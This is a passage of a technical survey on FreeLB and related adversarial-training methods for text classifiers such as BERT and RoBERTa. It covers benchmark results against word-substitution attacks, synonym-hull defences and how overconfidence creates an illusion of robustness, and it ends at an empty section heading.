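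RoBERTa's large development-set gains nearly disappeared on the test sets, falling from 3.55 points to 0.2 on CoLA and from 2.52 to 0.5 on RTE. Ensembles may explain part of the drop, since averaging several models removes some of the errors that a regularizer would. For RTE, the test models also started from a model trained on the similar MNLI task. Tuning on the development sets may account for the rest.

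The pattern is similar on question answering. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's test accuracy from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easy questions and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the hard ones. With training on additional question sets, accuracy rose to 85.44% and 67.75%, the best of any single model at the time.

On the CommonsenseQA development set, FreeLB reached 78.81%, 1.25 points above Zhu and colleagues' own fine-tuned RoBERTa but only 0.38 above the published RoBERTa figure. The same model scored 71.84% on the test set, slightly below ordinary RoBERTa's 72.1%. A different FreeLB model reached 72.2%.

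### How much the loss rises near a text

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether FreeLB makes the loss flatter around each text. They measured the largest increase that a perturbation within a norm bound can cause:

$$\Delta L_{\max}(X,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(f_\theta(X),\,y\big)$$

To find the maximum, they ran PGD for 2,000 steps, about a thousand times as many as in training. In a preliminary check, searches from 100 random starts ended at almost the same loss, so the search is probably reliable. They used only development texts that all the compared models classify correctly: 227 from RTE, 850 from CoLA and 355 from MRPC. For each text, they set the norm bound slightly above the training value, then reduced it until a reference model, here the one trained with FreeLB, classified the text correctly after the attack.

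Losses in the table are in units of 10⁻⁴. The last column is the sum of the two medians divided by the median clean loss.

| Task | Training | Median clean loss | Median largest increase | Standard deviation of the increase | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 4.5 | 5.1 | 15,087 | 2.1 |
| RTE | PGD | 6.2 | 4.7 | 10,138 | 1.8 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1,614 | 1.7 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 5.2 | 6.1 | 13,118 | 2.2 |
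| CoLA | PGD | 436.1 | 128.2 | 1,300 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1,392 | 1.2 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 19 | 102 | 9,290 | 6.4 |
| MRPC | PGD | 54 | 57 | 3,210 | 2.1 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 27 | 36 | 1,670 | 2.3 |

FreeLB had the smallest median increase on all three tasks. However, the medians describe texts that the models are not close to misclassifying. On RTE, the ordinary model gives the correct answer a probability of about 99.95%, and the worst perturbation lowers this to about 99.90%.

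At such high confidence, the increase in loss also depends on the model's initial confidence. With two classes, the loss is then roughly *e*^(−*s*), where *s* is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's. If perturbations lower *s* equally in two models, the loss grows by the same factor in both, but by a smaller amount in the more confident one. The growth factor corrects for this only roughly, because it is calculated from medians rather than individual texts. By this measure, FreeLB and PGD training are about equal on RTE and MRPC, and both produce a flatter loss than ordinary fine-tuning. Much of FreeLB's apparent advantage over PGD training therefore reflects higher confidence on clean texts.

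The standard deviations, which appear only in the appendix, are very large. For the ordinary model on RTE, the standard deviation is 1.5 in plain units, about 3,000 times the median. With two possible classes, the model gets a text wrong once the loss exceeds 0.69, so the attack must have changed the model's answer on some texts. The median doesn't show these cases, which are the ones that matter for security.

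FreeLB's small standard deviation on RTE doesn't prove that it protects such texts, because the norm bounds came from the FreeLB model, which could by design withstand them. When the bounds came from the PGD model instead, the standard deviation on RTE rose from 0.16 to 1.11 for FreeLB and fell from 1.01 to 0.18 for PGD training. The same reversal occurred on MRPC. The medians barely changed, and FreeLB's remained the lowest.

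Citing theoretical work, Zhu and colleagues say that a flatter loss can improve generalization and that their accuracy figures are consistent with this. The RTE scores of the models in the test fit the theory, at 86.69 for the ordinary model, 87.41 for PGD and 89.21 for FreeLB. On MRPC, FreeLB had the smallest loss increase, but the ordinary model scored higher (91.67 against 91.17). That difference is only two sentence pairs, so it is weak evidence against the theory. The PGD model on CoLA is a clearer exception, because its median loss increase was 21 times that of the ordinary model, but it scored 70.84 against 69.91. The test covers only perturbed embeddings, and a flat loss there does not necessarily protect a model against changed words.

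### Noise, penalties and VILLA

If flatness helps, a model might achieve it without searching for the worst direction. R3F, the random-noise method of Aghajanyan and colleagues, reached median scores of 91.1 on MNLI, 88.4 on RTE and 70.6 on CoLA, compared with 90.6, 88.1 and 71.1 for FreeLB. Random noise alone did little in the film-review experiment of Miyato and colleagues, so R3F's benefit may come from its penalty on changed outputs.

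*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) proposed perturbations that both raise the loss and shift the model's internal representation of the text. Perturbations that only shifted the representation still improved BERT on a dialogue reading test (DREAM) and a commonsense test (AlphaNLI). On MNLI, removing the goal of raising the loss caused a large drop in performance. The value of searching for perturbations that raise the loss thus seems to depend on the task.

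On the smallest datasets, almost any stabilizing method may be enough to improve accuracy. SMART combines a penalty on perturbed outputs with a penalty that keeps each update from changing the model's predictions too much. Jiang and colleagues tested the two penalties separately with BERT-base on RTE. Accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71.2% with full SMART, 71.2% with only the penalty on perturbed outputs, and 70.8% with only the penalty on updates. A gain on RTE is therefore poor evidence that perturbations in particular are responsible. On MNLI, however, the penalty on perturbed outputs produced most of the gain.

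VILLA combines the accumulated update with such a penalty. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, developed it for models that answer questions about pictures. Several of FreeLB's developers worked on it. Its loss has three parts: the loss on the clean input, the loss on perturbed inputs, and a term that grows as the model's probabilities for the clean and perturbed inputs move apart. The last term is a symmetric KL divergence,

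$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where *p* and *q* are the two sets of class probabilities. FreeLB can leave a model 99% sure of the right answer on one version and 80% sure on another, but this term pushes the two figures together. It comes closer to the invariance that Sokolić and colleagues analysed, and they too recommend an explicit penalty.

Gan and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning UNITER, a model that processes text and picture features together. VQA consists of questions about pictures, and VCR requires the model to choose both an answer and the reason for it.

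| Model and training | VQA | VCR |
|---|---|---|
| UNITER-base, ordinary | 72.70 | 57.31 |
| UNITER-base, FreeLB | 72.82 | 58.73 |
| UNITER-base, VILLA | 73.29 | 59.30 |
| UNITER-large, ordinary | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| UNITER-large, FreeLB | 73.87 | 63.24 |
| UNITER-large, VILLA | 74.32 | 63.99 |

FreeLB helped on VCR but had almost no effect on VQA, while VILLA improved both. Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the KL term. With LXMERT, another vision-and-language model, VILLA lowered accuracy on the training data and raised it on the validation data, as expected if it reduces overfitting.

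VILLA also suggests that the contrast between images and text in clean accuracy may depend on where the perturbation enters the model. Gan and colleagues perturbed the feature vectors that an object detector had computed from each picture, rather than the pixels. When they perturbed only these vectors, UNITER-base scored 73.50 on VQA and 59.68 on VCR. Perturbing only the words gave the same VQA score and almost the same VCR score. Those runs also used adversarial training during pre-training, so not all of the gain over ordinary UNITER comes from fine-tuning.

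## Whether a perturbed embedding stands for a changed word

Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy rather than security. It keeps its perturbations of the embeddings within a norm bound ε, and most word substitutions probably change the embeddings by more than ε. A model that withstands every allowed perturbation may therefore still fail when a word is substituted. Zhu and colleagues call their adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no choice of words could. That would be true if the perturbations had no bound.

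### A word swap as a displacement

When an attacker replaces word *a* with word *b* at position *i*, row *i* of X changes from V_a to V_b. This is the same as adding a perturbation that is V_b − V_a in that row and zero everywhere else. An unrestricted embedding adversary can therefore reproduce any word swap, and it can also move an embedding to a point that matches no word. Training against such an adversary would be useless, though, because it could turn a positive review into a negative one while the label stayed positive.

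With a norm bound, a change of *k* words is within reach only if

$$\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2+\dots+d_k^2}\ \le\ \epsilon$$

where each *d* is the distance between the old and new embeddings of one changed word. If all the distances are equal, the left side is *d*√*k*, so changing nine words takes three times the reach of changing one.

Neither adversary is stronger than the other. The embedding adversary can shift every token's embedding slightly, including those of the function words that TextFooler doesn't change, while the text adversary can shift a few embeddings a long way.

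If the new word splits into more tokens than the old one, every later token moves down a row, so X changes almost everywhere even though the text has hardly changed. FreeLB also trains on only a few points within the bound ε, so even a swap within that bound may be far from all of them.

### Distances between embeddings

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports distances between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT whose embeddings have 128 numbers. It measures how far each of the 30,522 tokens is from its nearest neighbour, counting only the coordinate in which the two differ most. The median distance is 0.106 and the smallest is 0.030. FreeLB uses Euclidean distance, which is at least as large. If the 128 coordinate differences roughly follow a bell curve, the largest is two to three times the typical one, which puts the median Euclidean distance at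 about 0.4 to 0.6.

By this estimate, swapping one token for its nearest neighbor would reach or exceed most of FreeLB's perturbation bounds for RoBERTa-large, which range from 0.15 to 0.6 on eight GLUE tasks. The perturbations used in training were shorter than these bounds, at an estimated 0.11 to 0.36. Thirteen such swaps, about 30% of the words in an average AG News item, would need a perturbation of length 1.4 to 2.2. The comparison is rough because RoBERTa-large's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and may be on a different scale.

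In a preliminary check of how much the loss rises near a text, Zhu and colleagues set ε to 1% of the norm of the text's embeddings, a relative limit that avoids the problem of scale. In a text of 25 tokens with equally long embeddings, this lets a single token's embedding move by up to 5% of its length, which turns it by at most about three degrees. A word swap would fit within this limit only if the two words had almost identical embeddings.

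The tokens nearest a word in a model's embedding space are often not its synonyms, as Miyato and colleagues found with "good" and "bad". Researchers usually take an attacker's synonyms from a different set of vectors. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) allows as substitutes up to eight nearest neighbours in "counter-fitted" vectors, which place antonyms far apart, while its classifier uses other vectors. *InfoBERT* (2020) defines adversarial text by requiring each changed word's embedding to lie within ε of the original, on the grounds that most attacks already limit distances in a semantic embedding space. This definition does not account for the difference between the two sets of vectors, since words that are close in the attacker's may be far apart in the model's.

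Some word swaps outside the norm bound change the meaning of the text, so a classifier shouldn't be expected to keep its answer under them. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four methods of attacking BERT by word substitution. From human ratings of individual substitutions and a probabilistic analysis, they concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. A norm bound is a poor way to exclude such swaps, however, because the embedding of "bad" may be closer to that of "good" than a true synonym's is.

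### The 2021 benchmark

Li and colleagues ran the most direct early test of whether training on short perturbations protects against word swaps. They trained BERT with eleven existing or new defences and attacked every model under the same limits, using TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack uses a BERT model to generate replacements that fit the context, rather than taking them from a fixed synonym list.

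The caps on changed words, 30% for AG News and 10% for IMDB, allowed about 13 changes in an average news item and 21 in an average review. The attackers could make 50 queries for each word in the text, and the altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. Li and colleagues chose the limit of 50 substitutes per word because allowing more hardly lowered accuracy any further. They measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 random test texts and clean accuracy on the full test set:

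| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD training | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
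| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
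| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

MixADA trains on blends of original and attacked texts. SAFER and RanMASK average the model's predictions over many randomly altered copies of a text. SAFER replaces some words with synonyms, and RanMASK hides some words. FreeLB++ is the benchmark's own variant of FreeLB.

Ordinary FreeLB raises BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB, and it scores higher than PGD training in all six comparisons. A model trained with it still gets more than half of the texts wrong under every attack. Its clean accuracy is slightly above BERT's on both datasets, whereas ASCC lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points on AG News and 4.3 on IMDB.

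Training on attacked texts worked better than FreeLB on AG News under two of the three attacks, but worse on IMDB under all three. Li and colleagues point out that this defence also requires knowing the attack in advance. On IMDB, SAFER was the only existing defence that came near FreeLB++.

FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy in five of the six attack columns. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where it scored 41.8%, below FreeLB's 43.9% and RanMASK's 49.5%. With 1,000 texts, the 2.1-point gap between FreeLB++ and FreeLB is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. But FreeLB++ did not have the 20-point lead over FreeLB here that it had under TextFooler.

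### FreeLB++ and the length of the perturbation

FreeLB++ drops the projection and takes more ascent steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. (The paper lists these numbers as step sizes, but its other experiments make clear that they are numbers of steps.) Without the projection, the perturbation's length depends on the steps. Each has length α, so by the triangle inequality

$$\|\delta_t\|_F\ \le\ \|\delta_0\|_F+t\,\alpha$$

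Li and colleagues leave out the random start and give the limit as *t*α. With α = 0.1, the last perturbation in FreeLB is at most 0.1 from the random start after two rounds. After 30 rounds it can be 2.9 away, but only if all the steps point in the same direction. That distance is further than the estimated reach for thirteen swaps.

To separate the effect of the bound, Li and colleagues trained BERT on AG News with different values of ε:

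| ε | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No projection | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The last two rows are identical because the steps were too short for any perturbation to reach length 1. Under TextFooler, a wider bound helped both PGD training and FreeLB a great deal, as one would expect if short perturbations fail to cover word swaps. Under BERT-Attack, it helped only PGD training.

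At the largest bound, PGD training and FreeLB differ by only 0.6 points under TextFooler, and at ε = 0.1 PGD training is 7.5 points ahead. So the length of the perturbation seems to matter more for robustness than whether the update averages several gradients.

Reach can't be the whole explanation, however. At ε = 0.01, which is almost certainly too small for any word swap, FreeLB scored 30.5%, compared with 21.8% for PGD training under the same bound and 19.1% for undefended BERT. FreeLB may do better than PGD because it averages gradients over several passes, which reduces random variation if each pass has its own dropout mask. Chance differences between training runs may also contribute.

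The table also suggests that the benchmark's FreeLB baseline used an unusually small bound. Li and colleagues call 0.01 the usual ε and cite FreeLB for it, but Zhu and colleagues used that value only for the pronoun task WNLI. The main FreeLB result (31.6%) is close to the 30.5% in the table for ε = 0.01. With FreeLB's more typical bounds of 0.15 to 0.6, the baseline's accuracy would probably have been between 36% and 46%, which would reduce FreeLB++'s lead under TextFooler from 20 points to between 6 and 15.

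Li and colleagues then varied the number of steps, without a projection. Clean accuracy was highest at about 5 steps for both FreeLB++ and the corresponding version of PGD training. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and about 10 for the PGD version. They suggest that a few steps explore too small a region, while too many produce examples unlike the original texts.

In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) perturbed the embeddings of a news item with about 30 ascent steps of length 5, far longer than FreeLB's usual steps, and then converted them back into the nearest tokens. In a sentence about the golfer Tiger Woods, "already" became "strong" and "out on" became "partners love". So a perturbation can be long enough to change a word without producing a synonym. TextFooler's version of the same item was also poor, since it replaced "majors", meaning golf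 tournaments, with "commandant".

More steps also take more time. Formento and colleagues found that training BERT with FreeLB++ on MR, a set of film-review snippets, took nearly 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Later tests of FreeLB++

FreeLB++ did less well in some later tests. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, trained BERT-base with 10, 30 and 50 steps. Their attackers could change 15% of the words in SST-2 sentences, which average 17 words, and 10% in IMDB reviews. These are the results for clean texts and under TextFooler:

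| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 32.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 |
| FreeLB | 93.1 | 42.7 | 91.3 | 34.6 |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 93.3 | 41.9 | 92.1 | 39.5 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 45.6 | 92.3 | 49.8 |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.0 | 45.5 | 92.3 | 50.2 |

With 30 steps, FreeLB++ improved on FreeLB by 15 points on IMDB but only 2.9 points on SST-2, and the smaller gain may be due to chance. Under the TextBugger attack on SST-2, FreeLB did slightly better than every version of FreeLB++. Going from 30 to 50 steps added almost nothing on either dataset and lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 by 1.4 points.

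Text length may explain the difference. An attacker can change two or three words in an average SST-2 sentence but about twenty in a review. By the *d*√*k* rule, a perturbation must be about three times as large to cover the changes to a review, so larger perturbations should matter more for reviews.

Formento and colleagues' results on MR fit this pattern. Under TextFooler, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy only from 13.8% to 16.4% and RoBERTa's from 12.0% to 20.0%. Under TextBugger, FreeLB++ lowered BERT's accuracy from 5.8% to 3.8%.

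### TAVAT and perturbations for each token

Li and Qiu (2020) take another approach to the mismatch in *TAVAT*, controlling each token's perturbation separately. They object that FreeLB's single norm bound treats important and trivial words alike. They also object to starting the perturbation at random, because the same word often carries similar information in different texts.

TAVAT keeps a table with one stored perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a batch, its perturbation η starts from the stored one, and after the last ascent step the program saves the new value. The search for a common word can therefore continue from one batch to the next. For token *i*, each step is

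$$\eta^i\leftarrow n^i\left(\eta^i+\alpha\,\frac{g^i}{\|g^i\|}\right),\qquad n^i=\frac{\|\eta^i\|}{\max_j\|\eta^j\|}$$

where *g*^i is the gradient for that token alone. The factor *n*^i is 1 for the token with the longest perturbation and smaller for the others. Li and Qiu describe it as giving more room to tokens with larger gradients, but the formula uses the length of the perturbation, not of the gradient.

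Suppose three tokens have perturbations of length 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, α is 0.1, and every gradient points along the existing perturbation. The factors are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the new lengths are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5. The longest perturbation grows while the others shrink. This resembles a word-substitution attack, which changes a few words a lot and leaves the rest unchanged.

The maximum size of the total perturbation hardly changes, though. TAVAT still projects the combined token perturbations so that their norm over the whole text is at most ε. It also adds an ordinary FreeLB perturbation with its own bound of ε, so the norm of the two together is at most 2ε. Like FreeLB, it updates the parameters with the gradient averaged over all rounds.

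TAVAT raised BERT-base's clean accuracy on RTE to 74.0%, compared with 70.0% for FreeLB without dropout-mask reuse and 63.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the stored perturbations lowered the score to 73.0%, and removing the token-level scaling lowered it to 72.5%. Storing perturbations only for special markers, such as the one at the front of the text, still gave 73.5%. An attacker can't replace these markers with synonyms, so the accuracy gain doesn't seem to require perturbations that imitate changed words.

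The evidence on robustness is weaker. In Li and Qiu's test with TextFooler on IMDB, TAVAT's accuracy under attack was 15.8%, against 13.6% for ordinary BERT. (The same table lists TAVAT's clean accuracy as 98.9%, probably an error, since another table in the paper gives 95.7%.) The attack had to change 17.3% of the words, compared with 6.1% for BERT. This may explain why TAVAT did better in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where it kept 28.2% accuracy. That benchmark let attacks change only 10% of the words, so an attack that needs to change 17% would usually fail. Even there, TAVAT was no more robust than FreeLB under TextFooler.

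### Staying between the synonyms

ASCC and DNE replace the norm bound with a region built from each word's synonyms. The word's embedding may move to any weighted average of itself and its synonyms' embeddings, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. These averages form the convex hull of the embeddings. For a word with two synonyms, the hull is a triangle with the three words' embeddings at its corners.

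Every listed swap is a corner of this region, however far apart the embeddings are, and the adversary can also reach all the points in between. Within this synonym list, the embedding adversary is therefore strictly stronger than the text adversary. However, training only approximates the worst point, so it does not guarantee robustness.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, introduced ASCC. They argue that a ball around a word is a bad fit for its synonyms, because it either leaves some out or takes in a lot of irrelevant space. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For word *i* with *T* permitted words, counting itself, ASCC writes the perturbed embedding as

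$$\hat v_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T}w_{ij}\,v_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}e^{u_{ik}}}$$

where *v*_ij is the embedding of the *j*-th permitted word. The ascent steps change the numbers *u*, which can take any value. The softmax turns them into valid weights, so the point always stays inside the region and no projection is necessary.

Most points in the region are still mixtures that match no word. ASCC therefore subtracts an entropy penalty from the adversary's objective, which encourages the adversary to put nearly all the weight on one word. With a convolutional network on IMDB, the best weighting of this penalty raised accuracy under PWWS, another synonym attack, from 61.6% to 78.3%. A penalty that was too strong weakened the search, and accuracy under a second attack fell.

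The averages also change which embeddings training updates. FreeLB treats δ as a constant, so the only embeddings it updates are those of the words in the text. In ASCC, the perturbed embedding depends on all the synonyms, so training updates their embeddings too.

On IMDB, Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with training in a norm ball around each word, for which they reported the best result from radii between 0.1 and 1. Their genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most damaging ones. Under this attack, a recurrent network's accuracy was 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% with the norm ball and 79.0% with ASCC. Clean accuracy, in the same order, was 88.5%, 84.6% and 82.5%. With BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

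*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) had used the same kind of region in its method, DNE. DNE draws the starting weights, which add up to 1, at random from a Dirichlet distribution and then adjusts them with ascent steps. Like FreeLB, it trains on every point the search visits. At test time, it averages predictions over several random points near the input.

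DNE's training region also includes the synonyms of each synonym. If an attacker replaces "film" with "picture", DNE samples around "picture" at test time, and the synonyms of "picture" may lie outside a region built only from the synonyms of "film". With the full method, accuracy under a genetic attack on IMDB was 75.4%. It fell by 45.0 points without the wider region, by 34.6 without the ascent steps, and by 12.8 when only the original word's embedding was updated.

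BERT lost less clean accuracy with DNE than with ASCC, although the tasks differed. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, DNE raised BERT's accuracy under the genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 89.3%.

### When the defender knows the synonyms

In those tests, the defender trained on the same synonym list that the attacker used. In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, the attacker took synonyms from counter-fitted vectors and the defender from GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. They then repeated the AG News test with a shared list:

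| Defence | TextFooler, separate lists | TextFooler, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 44.2 |

Sharing the list added 7 to 16 points, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. When the lists were separate, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The defence depends instead on the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender trained on, which Li and colleagues do not give.

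A defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses, so Li and colleagues recommend testing defences with separate synonym lists for attacker and defender. FreeLB++ needs no list and still scored 51.5% under TextFooler, more than any of the three defences scored with a shared list. ASCC and DNE also did badly in a later test by Zhu, Gu and colleagues, scoring 22.2% and 14.9% under TextFooler on IMDB, while an undefended BERT scored 30.7%.

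### Combining real substitutions with small perturbations

A defender can also substitute actual words to make the large part of the displacement and use the gradient for a small part. Zhu, Gu and colleagues proposed this in a method called GAT. They substitute words in each training text until the classifier gets it wrong, then undo the last substitution so that the classifier is right again. The altered text has several changed words and lies just on the correct side of the decision boundary. GAT then applies embedding perturbations to both the original and the altered text.

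A model trained only on the successful attacks had about 15% accuracy on clean SST-2 texts, while one trained only on versions with the last change undone had about 93%. With a single ascent step, GAT reached 58.3% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, compared with 50.2% for FreeLB++ with 50 steps. On SST-2 the two were about equal, at 45.8% and 45.5%. Zhu, Gu and colleagues generated the altered texts only once, so the texts may not stay near the decision boundary as the model changes.

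SemRoDe, Formento and colleagues' method, uses word substitutions without embedding perturbations. It penalizes the distance between the model's internal features for a group of original texts and for their altered versions. On MR, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 39.0% after training on TextFooler's own substitutions and 38.2% after training on those of PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The defence therefore worked almost as well in this test without the attacker's synonym source. Generating the substitutions and training the model took about a quarter of FreeLB++'s time.

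## Real and apparent robustness to word substitution

Accuracy under attack rises when a model has fewer adversarial examples, but it also rises when an attack fails to find the ones that exist. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes attacks fail in this way. The term comes from work on images, where attacks follow the gradient. TextFooler and similar attacks on text rely on changes in the class probabilities instead. If a model is almost always close to 100% confident, these probabilities hardly change, so the attack has little to guide it.

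### How extreme confidence misleads an attack

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how easily this can happen. They used temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

Here *l*_c is the model's score for class *c*. A temperature below 1 pushes the highest probability towards 100%, and a temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the highest-scoring class is the same at any temperature. An adversarial example at one temperature is therefore an adversarial example at every other temperature.

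Suppose a two-class model scores the correct class 4 points above the wrong one. Deleting an unimportant word reduces the gap to 3.9, and deleting an important one reduces it to 2. At T = 1, the probability of the correct class falls from 98.2% to 98.0% without the unimportant word and to 88.1% without the important one, so the attack can identify the important word. At T = 0.1, all three probabilities are so close to 1 that single precision, the usual number format for these models, rounds them to exactly 1. Deleting either word then seems to have no effect.

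Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's ranking of the words for an ordinary model with its ranking for an overconfident copy. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They attribute the low correlation to a noisy signal. The noise probably comes from rounding. On a two-class task, a smaller gap between the two classes' scores means a lower probability for the predicted class at any temperature, so exact arithmetic would give both models the same ranking.

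### Calibrating the model before the attack

An attacker can undo the effect by choosing a new temperature. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct on about 90% of the texts for which it is 90% confident. Temperature calibration looks for the temperature that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled texts:

$$T_a=\arg\min_T\ \sum_i-\log P(y_i\mid x_i;T)$$

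The attacker then runs the attack on a copy of the model that uses this temperature and tries the altered texts on the original model. This requires access to the raw scores.

Raina and colleagues did this with DeBERTa-base on Rotten Tomatoes, the film-review snippets also called MR. They used four attacks. TextFooler and PWWS substitute synonyms, BAE takes replacements from a BERT model, and DeepWordBug alters characters. In the table, each pair gives accuracy under attack before and after calibration, in per cent:

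| Model | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 31.39 → 31.39 | 17.82 → 17.80 | 20.42 → 20.46 | 20.11 → 20.05 |
| FreeLB | 88.74 | 32.52 → (misprint) | 19.51 → 19.50 | 24.55 → 24.35 | 24.52 → 24.54 |
| PGD training | 88.24 | 33.65 → 33.65 | 19.92 → 19.90 | 26.70 → 26.74 | 26.05 → 26.10 |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 88.96 | 37.71 → 31.39 | 54.35 → 17.82 | 59.29 → 20.45 | 65.60 → 21.64 |
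| Ordinary, gradient normalization | 88.56 | 33.71 → 32.40 | 47.22 → 18.79 | 53.03 → 21.36 | 59.10 → 21.11 |
| PGD training, gradient normalization | 88.59 | 39.94 → 33.71 | 58.02 → 17.73 | 64.45 → 25.20 | 67.02 → 25.74 |

(The paper's calibrated figure for FreeLB under BAE repeats its clean accuracy, which is almost certainly a mistake.)

Making the ordinary model overconfident tripled its accuracy under TextFooler, although it gave the same answer to every text as before. For at least 36% of the test texts, TextFooler therefore missed an adversarial example that it had found against the ordinary model. Calibration removed the whole apparent gain. Overconfidence raised accuracy least under BAE. On AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%, a larger gain than on Rotten Tomatoes.

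Extreme underconfidence can also make a model seem more robust to an attack than it is. A copy of the model with an average confidence of 50.00007% kept 32.2% accuracy under DeepWordBug, compared with 20.1% for the original. Ordinary calibration lowered the copy's accuracy only to 31.5%, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage lowered it to 22.0%.

Testing a model on texts altered to fool a different model is a poor substitute for calibration. Raina and colleagues tried this with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that also made the model overconfident. The model's accuracy was 56.5% when TextFooler attacked it directly and 52.5% on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary model. After calibration, its accuracy was only 18.4%.

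### Two kinds of gradient normalization

The last two models in the table became overconfident by accident because their training divided the parameter gradient by its own length before every update. Average confidence on clean texts was 97.1% with ordinary training and 99.96% with this normalization. With gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shortens the gradient only when it exceeds a set length, average confidence was 97.0%.

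A likely explanation is that gradients normally shrink as a model learns to fit its training texts, so later updates change the model less. Normalization scales the small gradients back up to full length, so training keeps pushing the class scores apart even after the model classifies the texts correctly.

FreeLB, as Zhu and colleagues define it, normalizes the gradient for the perturbation δ but not the accumulated parameter gradient, so it lacks the step that caused overconfidence in these experiments. Raina and colleagues report that FreeLB showed the same illusion when they added parameter-gradient normalization, though they don't give figures.

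### What calibration says about FreeLB

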